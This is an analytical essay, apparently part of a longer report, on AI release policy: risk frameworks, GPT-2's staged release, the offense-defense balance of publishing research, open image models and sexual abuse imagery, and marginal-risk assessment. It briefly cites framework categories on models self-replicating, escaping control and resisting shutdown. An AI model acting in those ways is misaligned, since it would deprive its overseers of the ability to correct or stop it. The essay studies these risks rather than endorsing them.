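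Experts disagreed about the revision, according to Fortune (2025). Some praised OpenAI for its clearer risk categories and its greater emphasis on threats such as models that replicate themselves. Others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were worried. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Fortune that downgrading persuasion looked like a mistake, because language models were becoming more persuasive.

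Another problem is that restrictions on political use take effect only after release, and the operators of a covert campaign will conceal what they are doing. OpenAI has caught some of them, including the Russian group behind the fake research centre in Latin America, but only after they had started using ChatGPT. By testing a new model before release, the company could at least learn how much more persuasive it was than the last one. It is less clear whether that information would ever justify withholding a model.

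Five months later, in September 2025, Google did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its framework, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google accepts that this kind of harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. It has kept the category but treats those points as reasons to avoid the most costly security measures.

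Manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices align with SB 53 and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers the same four risks that the code specifies: cyber offence, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The EU code seems to have led OpenAI to address manipulation again, though without restoring the old threshold.

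### Severe harms and frequent harms

OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and Google DeepMind (2025) gives a similar reason. A practical argument for a high bar is that almost any good language model can write a convincing scam message, so a rule against releasing models that help fraudsters would block nearly all good models, along with their legitimate uses. For biological weapons, a developer can ask more narrowly whether a model gets a novice past a particular obstacle.

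Companies can also respond to fraud as it happens, by closing accounts and adjusting their safeguards, but they can't responsibly wait for a pandemic before acting. Saeri and colleagues argue that for some of the most severe risks, action by the businesses and people who use a model would come too late or be too small to prevent the worst harm. The developer would therefore have to act before release.

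The objection is that common harms may never be serious enough in any single incident for anyone to consider delaying a release. The FBI recorded nearly $893 million in AI-linked losses in 2025. Even if one autonomous system had stolen all of it in a single incident, the loss would have been below SB 53's $1 billion threshold. At the 2025 rate, losses would take more than 220 years to reach $200 billion, roughly the least that OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" could mean. Sexual imagery fits these definitions even less well, because deaths and dollars don't measure most of what its victims suffer.

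A standard method in risk management is to multiply the impact of a harm by its likelihood, which Saeri and colleagues note is the approach of the international standard ISO 31000. On that basis, $893 million a year in fraud losses equals a yearly chance of about 0.45% of a $200 billion catastrophe. Anyone who thinks the real chance is higher has a reason to put the catastrophe first, at least in financial terms. Many experts do think it is higher, and the survey's average estimates of catastrophic harm by 2030 were far above that level, although its definition started at $100 billion. But those estimates are opinions about future events, while the fraud losses are real and probably undercounted. The calculation also supports only an order of priority, and doesn't justify leaving fraud out of release decisions.

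All three companies say they deal with less severe harms elsewhere. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, OpenAI to its wider safety measures, and Google to its broader responsibility practices. This is a fairly good answer for a hosted model but a much weaker one for open weights, which the developer can't recall. The developer of an open image generator could stay below every threshold in the table and still give abusers an effective tool for making sexual images.

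Google's lower tier could include such harms without equating them with a pandemic. A tracked level for sexual imagery, for example, could require a developer to test how easily people can remove a model's safeguards before the developer publishes the weights. The required safeguards would be proportionate to the harm, as they already are for smaller CBRN attacks. Such a rule would probably delay few releases, but the developer would have to examine the risk while it could still withhold the model.

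## GPT-2 in 2019: staged release and the argument over disclosure

In February 2019, OpenAI had to decide what to do with a text generator called GPT-2. It had no threshold to consult, because it didn't publish its first Preparedness Framework until December 2023. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, withheld the full version because people might misuse it, and released the rest in steps over nine months. It saw almost no misuse in that time, but this is weak evidence that the delay prevented any. The decision also started an argument about what AI researchers should publish, and the resulting theory applies to much more than text generators.

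### The announcement and the four releases

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It could continue a given opening coherently for a page or more, though getting a good sample usually took a few tries. It produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, and sometimes described physically impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

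OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four ways in which people might misuse such a model:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- automating abusive or fake posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing

The 2018 report on malicious use raised similar concerns. The announcement lists tactics but not who would use them, and it doesn't estimate how much GPT-2 would add to what a spammer could already do with templates or paid writers.

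OpenAI withheld the larger versions, the training code and the training data. Readers of the paper knew roughly how to build GPT-2 and lacked mainly the data, the trained weights and the money for computing. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but wrote that its strategy would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

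| 2019 | Version released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

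(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and older accounts use those figures.)

Alongside the staged release, OpenAI gave four academic partners early access to larger versions of GPT-2. Cornell University studied whether people believed the text, the Middlebury Institute studied extremist uses, the University of Texas at Austin studied detection, and the University of Oregon studied bias. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the agreement that OpenAI drew up for such partners. A partner had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher and get written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. This veto was fairly narrow, though OpenAI would have decided what counted as a safety ground.

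### What the partners found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. In an early experiment, a person picked out good samples, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

Their later study did not use a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all starting from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program then removed stray text such as advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter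 version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

The difference between the two largest versions wasn't statistically significant, although 19 readers gave the full model top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. Many readers complained that they couldn't follow the logic of a story. One pointed out a reference to "2 long and bitter nuclear wars" between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written the story. Because every story started from the same sentence, the scores may not carry over to other subjects.

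OpenAI gave the full model's small improvement over the previous version as a reason for releasing it. This argument is reasonable but limited, because OpenAI had itself set the baseline in August. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter version, and 0.65 of those points came with the August release. A developer that compares each version only with the one before it could release a large increase in ability as a series of small ones. The same problem comes up whenever someone judges a model by its marginal risk.

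OpenAI's simple detector from May, which looked at single words and pairs of words, was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% on text from the largest. Guessing would score 50%. For the November release, OpenAI trained a detector based on RoBERTa, a language model of a different design that doesn't generate text, and reached about 95%.

A detector that is 95% accurate isn't reliable enough to use on its own. Suppose a platform checks a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and the detector is wrong about 5% of each kind. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but it also flags 49,500 posts by people, so about five flags in six are false. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.99%. An adversary can also make detection harder by fine-tuning GPT-2, which means training it further on a narrow collection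 of text. In one of OpenAI's tests, accuracy fell to 76% after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, each from a different ideology, and used keyword counts and topic clustering to check whether the output matched its source. It mostly did, although one model occasionally produced a few lines arguing against its ideology, perhaps because a text in its training data quoted opponents in order to answer them. In a test on a small sample, a detector that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built for their own text generator, Grover, missed most of the fine-tuned text. But it hardly ever flagged human writing as machine-written, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same account would give an analyst grounds for suspicion.

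The Middlebury researchers showed that an extremist group could produce propaganda this way. They didn't test whether any group wanted to, or whether the text would persuade anyone. Solaiman and colleagues treated the work mainly as information about a threat, and it didn't stop the November release.

### The copies

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two of the replications became public arguments.

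Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich with no research funding, trained a model the same size as GPT-2 for about a week on Google's specialised chips. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy announced that the model would go public on 1 July unless somebody gave a convincing reason why it shouldn't. After talking to other researchers, including people at OpenAI, Leahy decided against release. The model also turned out to be much weaker than it had looked. On a standard word-prediction test, where lower scores are better, it scored 109.47 and GPT-2 scored 8.63. In the *Addendum*, Leahy attributed the gap to small differences in the training set-up and said the hardware had been at least equal to OpenAI's. Even a capable student with the published method and enough computing power could therefore fail to produce a working copy.

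Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had more success. They adapted the Grover team's published code, rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit, and trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters that did about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran. They released it in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the value of the computing, which Google supplied, at about $50,000. Neither student had worked on language models before. They argued that many people could therefore do the same, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

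AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the Brown replication as a case showing that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could also have replicated GPT-2. That is fair, but the students had help that a spammer might have lacked, including free computing. And they could reuse Grover's code only because another group had decided to publish it.

Computing costs have since stopped being an obstacle. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model comparable to GPT-2 in three hours for about $73, according to gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026), which puts OpenAI's original cost at $43,000. Withholding a model's weights delays public access to a comparable model, in this case by about six months.

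### Whether waiting helped

OpenAI divided possible misusers into three groups: people with little skill, people who could program well enough to build a spam tool, and well-resourced organisations such as state-backed hackers. It monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation or organised hate. It found people discussing misuse, but hardly any concrete plans and no malicious code. Most of these people didn't understand the technology. In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model.

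The finding is useful for the low-skilled group, because they often plan in public. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from this group was less immediate than OpenAI had thought. They conceded that state-backed groups are much harder to observe, and mentioned that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Watching forums would also miss one person working quietly. The Harvard student who sent GPT-2's comments to a public consultation in Idaho that year meant no harm, but a malicious person could have done the same without posting about it.

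There are at least three possible explanations for why OpenAI found little evidence of misuse. The delay may have kept a useful tool from people who would have misused it. GPT-2 may not have been good enough to be worth misusing, and Solaiman and colleagues thought it was still hard to produce convincing messages consistently without a lot of human supervision. Or misuse may have happened where OpenAI wasn't looking. We can't tell from the record which explanation is right. Almost nobody outside OpenAI and its partners had the original full model until November, so the monitoring up to then mostly tested the smaller versions. There was also no equally capable model released in full in February to compare it with.

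A delay can help without preventing any particular misuse if defenders make progress in the meantime. GLTR, a tool released during the delay that highlights words a model would rate as likely, raised untrained readers' accuracy at spotting machine-written text from 54% to 72%. OpenAI built its better detector and learned things from the Cornell and Middlebury studies that it hadn't known in February. This was all research on defences, and it's less clear that readers or platforms were any safer by November. The evidence supports saying only that the second explanation probably accounts for most of the apparent lack of misuse, since the Brown model was public from August and OpenAI reported no surge in misuse after its release.

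### The critics, and what OpenAI was testing

The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction to the decision among academics who work on language as largely negative. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance under an embargo, which is ordinary practice. The Next Web blamed this briefing for the wave of stories on 14 February about an AI too dangerous to release, and suggested that a fair headline would have been that OpenAI had improved its text generator.

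EFF, the digital rights group, made a narrower criticism. It left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI's own monitoring gives this criticism some support. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion of misuse on forums to media attention, and that discussion had declined by mid-May. The warning had drawn potential misusers' attention to GPT-2, though apparently without much result.

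Withholding the full model also hurt science because, as VentureBeat pointed out, outsiders couldn't fully verify or replicate the results. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that people would believe OpenAI because of its reputation, but that it had earned that reputation with open work. He added that less honest groups could use the same excuse to avoid being checked.

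Zhang's more original argument distinguishes destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Restricting access is the only protection against destructive technologies, but deception loses most of its power once everybody knows it is possible. Zhang thought this was why Photoshop did so little damage, and concluded that the best defence against a text generator is to publicize what it can do. This works fairly well for a startling picture of a president, but less well for product reviews, because a shopper who knows that machines write reviews still can't tell which ones to ignore. Zhang also accepted that a short delay might be right for some deceptive tools, and suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that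 people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

Critics correctly objected that others would soon copy the model, but OpenAI had conceded this at the start. It defended the staged release mainly as preparation for later models, because it expected the field to need norms for publishing risky work eventually and thought GPT-2 was a good occasion to try one out. By November, other groups had released larger language models, so holding back the last version of GPT-2 added very little security. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

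The staged release had some success as a trial of a norm. The Grover team held back its largest versions at first, Hugging Face decided not to release some of its internal models, and AI21 Labs released only a version equivalent in size to what was already public. Leahy dropped his plan to release his replication, but the Brown students released theirs. They tried several times to get technical details from GPT-2's developers but got no answers. OpenAI was mostly unable to learn how far other groups' replications had got, and a norm that depends on everybody waiting is hard to keep if nobody knows who else is about to publish.

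Critics could have pressed harder on the February announcement's failure to set any measure for judging the trial a failure. If misuse had been widespread, OpenAI could have said that caution was justified, and when there was hardly any, it could say that the process had given it confidence. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, looked back on the decision in 2024 and compared forecasting AI risks to trading shares, where you can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). That seems to describe GPT-2 well, since cheap machine-written propaganda and phishing did arrive, but with later models.

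### Five questions inside "publication norms"

Whittlestone and Ovadya trace the disagreement over withholding GPT-2 to three kinds of belief. People differ about the risks, including the risk that secrecy concentrates power in a few rich laboratories; about whether restriction works when somebody else may release the same thing; and about how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Someone could therefore support withholding GPT-2 as practice while thinking it harmless, and even someone who thought it dangerous could oppose withholding it as futile.

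They also split the idea of a publication norm into five questions:

1. What are the options for releasing a piece of research?
2. In which circumstances should researchers use each option?
3. What process should lead to the decision?
4. Who should take part in it?
5. Who should manage all of this, and pay for it?

OpenAI's experiment dealt mainly with the first. It showed that a developer could release a model by size, share it under contract, or publish its outputs without its weights. In May OpenAI listed considerations relevant to the second, such as how easy each version was to use and how soon others would replicate it, but didn't say how it weighed them. On the remaining three, OpenAI consulted widely and then decided for itself, at its own expense. Much of the accusation of hype was about OpenAI making the decision itself. Critics could still have called an outside body's decision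 mistaken, but they would have had less reason to call it a publicity stunt.

Biology and computer security have institutions for some of these tasks, such as specialist organisations that classify micro-organisms by risk. Whittlestone and Ovadya also suggest assessing risk before a project starts, as medical researchers do when they submit proposals to a review board. They concede that this is difficult in AI, where much research aims at general abilities. A proposal for GPT-2, for example, would have described training a model to predict the next word, which does not point to any particular misuse.

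### Whether a publication helps attackers or defenders

Both sides in the GPT-2 debate borrowed from computer security. OpenAI described its plan as "responsible disclosure", another name for the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. Its critics answered with maxims from the same field, such as that "security through obscurity" doesn't work. Gokaslan pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought that neither side had checked whether the comparison with computer security held.

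They ask about the security value of disclosure, which is the net effect of a publication on harm from misuse. A publication may help attackers do damage and may also help defenders prevent it, so its security value depends on which effect is larger. They leave out the other benefits of open research, such as faster progress and outside scrutiny, so a publication with a negative security value could still be worth making.

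Five factors decide the balance. The first two apply to attackers and defenders alike, and the other three concern only the defence.

Publishing knowledge gives attackers little if they would discover it themselves or get it from one another. It also gives little to defenders who already know about the problem. Shevlane and Dafoe refuse to count one popular version of this argument, that another research group is about to publish the same thing, because if every group reasons that way, everybody publishes. They think a researcher should ask what the whole field ought to decide.

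How much a publication helps an attacker depends on their capacity to use it. A theoretical paper is little use to someone who can't understand it, but a finished tool may be all they need. The people who gain most can apply the knowledge but not produce it, a position Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who is in that zone depends on what a researcher publishes. A new insight mainly helps experts, code helps people with less skill, and model weights help people who can't afford the training. For GPT-2 in 2019, that last group included anyone who could run a model but didn't have $50,000 for computing. It probably covered most of OpenAI's middle group, the people able to build a spam tool.

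A publication may alert people to a threat. Its effect on the resources for finding solutions depends on how many more people start working on a defence because of it.

Whether disclosing a weakness helps defenders depends partly on whether an effective solution exists. Some weaknesses are superficial, and others are built into the way a system works. Knowing exactly how to build a nuclear bomb would not have helped anyone defend a city against one.

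In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The reliable remedy was hard to spread because it meant replacing the whole system of locks, one building at a time. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

### A software bug and a fake article

The table applies the factors to a flaw in a widely used program and to a model that writes convincing text. The entries draw on Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis and on what happened with GPT-2.

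| Factor | Software bug | Synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| What people would have anyway | Attackers may well find the bug themselves, since bugs are easier to find than scientific discoveries | States could probably build a model, but small-time spammers probably couldn't. Large platforms could build one too |
| Capacity to use the work | Ready-made attack code helps almost anyone, and the maker's engineers can use a description at once | Weights help people who can't pay for training, while many possible victims have no use for them |
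| Resources for solutions | The maker usually knows the job is its own | Researchers built detectors, but no single organisation is responsible |
| Effective solution | Often a patch within weeks, which removes the flaw | Detectors make mistakes, and attackers can adapt to them |
| Cost of spreading it | Low, through automatic updates or one change to a website | High, because many platforms and readers would have to change what they do |

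Because attackers may already have a software bug, publishing it does less harm. It also does more good, since a complete fix is possible and the maker can deliver it to nearly everybody. These factors make a good case for publishing once the maker has had time to prepare the patch. With synthetic text, publication helps attackers who would otherwise have had nothing, and the defenders who learn of the problem have no complete fix to distribute.

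Shevlane and Dafoe attribute this to the way text generators exploit ordinary social habits, as voice fraud does. When an article is fluent, people assume a person wrote it. Warning them to distrust what they read may also make them distrust true reports.

The strongest reply concerns detection. The Grover team argued that the best defence against a text generator was the generator itself, which would mean that publishing the model helps defenders. But OpenAI found that a detector based on RoBERTa, which can't generate text, consistently outperformed one based on GPT-2 of equal size. Training it required GPT-2's outputs, which OpenAI had already published for all four versions in May, but didn't require releasing the weights. A researcher who wants to help defenders more than attackers could often publish outputs and withhold the weights. Outputs aren't a complete substitute, because defenders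 also need to know what a fine-tuned model writes, which requires the weights or a partner who has them.

Platforms also have a defence that doesn't depend on publication, which is to look at how quickly an account posts, how many accounts share an internet address and who is connected to whom. Solaiman and colleagues expected this information to remain central however good the text became. If they were right, releasing GPT-2 did less harm than the table implies, but it also did less good, because this defence would have worked without the release.

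Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They give no way of weighing the factors, so two people could fill in the table identically and still disagree. They also expect the answer to vary across AI research. If the research concerns a software flaw, for example, the left-hand column may be the better guide, even if an AI system found the flaw.

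### Attempts to write the norms down

OpenAI took the question of publication norms to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups. The two organisations held a discussion in March 2019 and began a joint project in June. In its recommendations, published in 2021, the Partnership asked researchers to disclose possible harmful consequences in their papers, research leaders to look for them earlier in a project, and conferences to set up a separate review for risky work. These proposals spread responsibility beyond the author, but they leave open what a reviewer should do with a paper that is both excellent and dangerous.

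The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), which draws on two workshops held with the Partnership, is more specific. One of its ideas is a risk score, for which each reviewer rates the likelihood of each listed harm from 0 to 5, multiplies each rating by a weight for the harm's severity, and adds up the results. If the reviewers' average is above a set limit, the journal rejects the paper, sends it to outside experts or imposes stricter conditions.

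Adding up the results can give several nuisances a higher score than a catastrophe. Four fairly likely nuisances, each with a weight of 2 and a rating of 4, would score 32 in total, while one unlikely catastrophe with a weight of 10 and a rating of 1 would score 10. A journal that used the method would need a separate rule for severe harms, or would have to give them very large weights.

The Institute also objects that the whole enterprise is open to abuse. A company with a stake in a model could use "alternative release strategies" as a pretext for suppressing evidence of the model's faults, and nobody could hold it responsible for censorship. Reviewers could also exaggerate the dangers of work by people from marginalised groups. The 2018 report had warned against using misuse as an excuse, but it relied on developers to explain themselves. The Institute proposes that publishers keep a public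 list of rejected papers with the reasons for each rejection. This would expose some abuses, but for the most dangerous papers, attackers could also use it to learn what to look for. The Institute also proposes an appeal to a second committee in cases of suspected discrimination. Confidential appeals might suit the most dangerous papers better than a public list.

Researchers were more open to review than the reaction to GPT-2 suggested. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and reported in 2021 that a strong majority wanted institutions to check work for potential harms before publication. But supporting review in general doesn't commit a researcher to accepting a particular decision not to publish.

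Conferences have mostly asked authors to reflect on the effects of their work. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring a statement of each paper's broader impact, and ICLR adopted a code of ethics for its 2021 meeting. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute worried that such statements would become an "ethics stamp" that authors add when the work is finished. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the free-form statement with a checklist that includes a question about harmful effects on society. Its reviewers can also refer a paper for a separate ethics review. ICML, another major conference, began requiring an impact statement in 2024.

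By the time a reviewer applies rules like these, the authors may already have put the paper's text, code and even model weights online. The rules also don't cover work that is never submitted to a conference. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on its own website, so no programme committee, however strict its rules, would have had a say in whether to release it.

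## Open weights: Stable Diffusion, gpt-oss and the test of marginal risk

OpenAI took nine months to publish all of GPT-2. Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions, became public much faster. The British company Stability AI released it to researchers in August 2022 and let anyone download it twelve days later. People soon used it to make sexual images of women and children, and nobody could withdraw the copies already downloaded. The harm was clear, but it was harder to tell how much of it the release had caused, because people had been faking such images for years. Researchers have since developed a way to assess this, and OpenAI applied a version of it to its own open model, gpt-oss, in 2025.

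### Two image generators in 2022

OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and at first let only a few hundred people use it. In July it began inviting a million more from a waiting list, and at the end of September it dropped the list. The model ran only on OpenAI's own computers. The company had removed explicit images from the training data, and it blocked certain requests and initially refused to edit photographs of realistic faces. It relaxed the rule on faces in September, and could have restored it the same day if the change had gone badly.

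Stable Diffusion came with a filter that checked each finished picture and blanked out any it classed as sexual. The filter was a separate program on the user's own computer, so the user could switch it off. The licence prohibited harmful uses, but Stability AI had no way of seeing who broke it. TechCrunch reported that a copy had leaked to the forum 4chan during the twelve days of restricted access, and that people there were using it to make nude pictures of celebrities. Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, told The Verge that it was up to users to behave ethically and legally.

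Users could also change the model itself, using a little further training to teach it to depict a particular person or a subject that the developer had left out. Stability AI filtered explicit material out of the training data for version 2, released in November 2022, but many users complained and stayed with version 1.5. The start-up Runway, which had published version 1.5, deleted it from Hugging Face in August 2024. By then it had been public for 22 months, and other people still had copies.

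### The evidence on sexual imagery

In a 2025 study of part of the trade, Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons that adapt open image generators to depict a particular person. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of them depicted women. Many of the add-ons were openly intended for making sexual images, though a download doesn't prove that somebody made one.

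The best evidence on AI-generated images of child abuse comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse material and gets it removed. It identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Some of the increase may reflect where its analysts looked, but hardly all of it.

American figures are harder to interpret. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Bloomberg later reported that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found known abuse material while checking its AI training data. Those reports concern old photographs of real abuse, so the total is a poor measure of how many new images people are making.

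Stable Diffusion's training data had the same problem. Stability AI used parts of LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 entries were suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations had confirmed about a thousand of them. Thiel worked largely by matching digital fingerprints of known images, so he would have missed newer material. The German non-profit that compiled the list withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Thiel thought that the material had probably influenced the models, but that removing it would not be enough to prevent misuse. The discovery is also an argument for openness, because outsiders could examine LAION-5B but can't examine the training data of most hosted models.

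Recent laws mostly target the people who make or spread the images. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In England and Wales, creating such an image of an adult, or asking somebody else to, has been an offence since February 2026. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill also included an offence of possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to make child abuse images. It would cover an add-on built for abuse, but probably not a general model like Stable Diffusion.

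### Grok and the limits of hosted access

A hosted service should have been able to prevent most of this. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit pictures with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. People began replying to women's photographs with requests to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images. The estimate includes pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, and the group didn't know whether the people shown had consented, so it isn't a count of non-consensual images. But even if only a small fraction were non-consensual, that would be a large number for eleven days.

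On 9 January 2026, xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. Five days later it said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothes. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the changes, it still produced sexualised pictures for 45 of their first 55 requests, often after they had said the person didn't consent.

Because xAI hosted Grok, it could stop the misuse at any moment, but it had no particular reason to do so until governments intervened. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations. When a model is a file on thousands of laptops, governments have no service to block and no company to investigate. Hosting may also have made the abuse worse, because X put the tool directly beneath the victims' photographs and gave the resulting images an audience. The case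 for hosted access over open weights therefore depends on the host monitoring its users and acting on what it finds.

### Six steps for judging marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about baselines. One can assess the marginal risk of open weights by comparing them with older tools or with a closed model, but comparing them with a closed model requires checking how well its safeguards work in practice. The paper proposes six steps for assessing marginal risk, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, and works through two examples.

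| Step | Altered sexual images of real people | Automated search for software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures | Lone hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Photo editing and face-swapping; one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 images of women | Attackers already have automated testing tools |
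| 3. Existing defences | Platforms can take images down, but the software is everywhere | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same testing tools |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | Vast numbers of images, models adapted to specific people, known victims | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model |
| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | Hard, since the models run on a phone or laptop | Easier, since defenders can use the models too and know their own systems |
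| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | People will go on misusing released models, however safe later ones are | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and invest in them |
| Conclusion in early 2024 | Considerable marginal risk | Low marginal risk |

Both threats existed before open models, so the second step doesn't separate them. They differ mainly in whether defenders can also benefit from the new ability. A program that finds flaws is as useful to the engineer who repairs them as to the intruder, but a woman whose colleague has made a sexual image of her gains nothing from having an image generator. Open models also let the colleague make the image without any skill at photo editing, whereas a capable hacker in 2024 already had good tools.

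The fifth step helps in choosing a remedy. Kapoor and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop the spread of general image models, but feasible to crack down on versions tailored for abuse and on sites that distribute the images. This view has some support. Civitai, the main site for the add-ons that the Oxford researchers counted, banned add-ons depicting real people in May 2025 after pressure from payment companies.

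Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to grade seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons. Six were incomplete. The exception was a study by Thiel and others on child sexual abuse material. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it can't show by itself that open models increased it.

The cybersecurity column no longer holds up well. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, lists an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For six releases of the Firefox browser, the model turned security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. Researchers did this, not criminals, but it undermines the assumption in the sixth step, because the defenders had already found the flaws and written the fixes, and an attacker needed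 only to act before users got the update. The 2024 conclusion may have been correct when Kapoor and colleagues reached it, and because they wrote the assumption down, readers can see what has changed.

The paper acknowledges that its steps are not a rule for deciding whether to release a model. Open weights have benefits, such as letting a hospital run a model without sending patients' data to anyone, and the framework has no method for weighing these against the risk. It also doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

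### Small increments and a moving baseline

The main objection to judging releases this way is that small steps can add up to a large increase in ability. This objection already applied to GPT-2, though in that case one company controlled all the steps. Suppose that the best open model scores 50 on some test of dangerous ability, that 80 would be alarming, and that developers regard an increase of three points as negligible. After ten releases that each add three points, the best open model scores 80, and every developer could truthfully say that its own model had added almost nothing.

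The baseline for marginal risk also rises when other companies' safeguards are weak. While Grok was producing undressed images of people on request, an open image generator would have looked less harmful by comparison, although victims were no safer. If developers may justify a release by comparing it with the least protected product on the market, one careless company lowers the standard for all of them.

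Defenders of the approach can reply that it fits the decision a developer actually faces. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers, withholding another prevents very little harm and gives up all the benefits of release. This argument differs from the excuse that Shevlane and Dafoe rejected in the GPT-2 debate, that somebody else is about to publish, because here the other model is already out and can't be recalled.

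I think the reply is right about a model released after comparable ones, but much weaker about one that has no predecessor. The first developer to publish the weights of a model above a dangerous level of ability can't point to an equivalent, and its release makes every later one look harmless. A fixed limit on absolute ability matters most for that developer. OpenAI's criterion that a risk be "net new" compared with the tools of 2021 works a little like such a limit, because the baseline stays fixed while models improve.

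### Training gpt-oss for the worst case

In August 2025, OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. Both handle only text, so image abuse wasn't an issue, and the company concentrated on the risks of biological weapons and cyberattacks.

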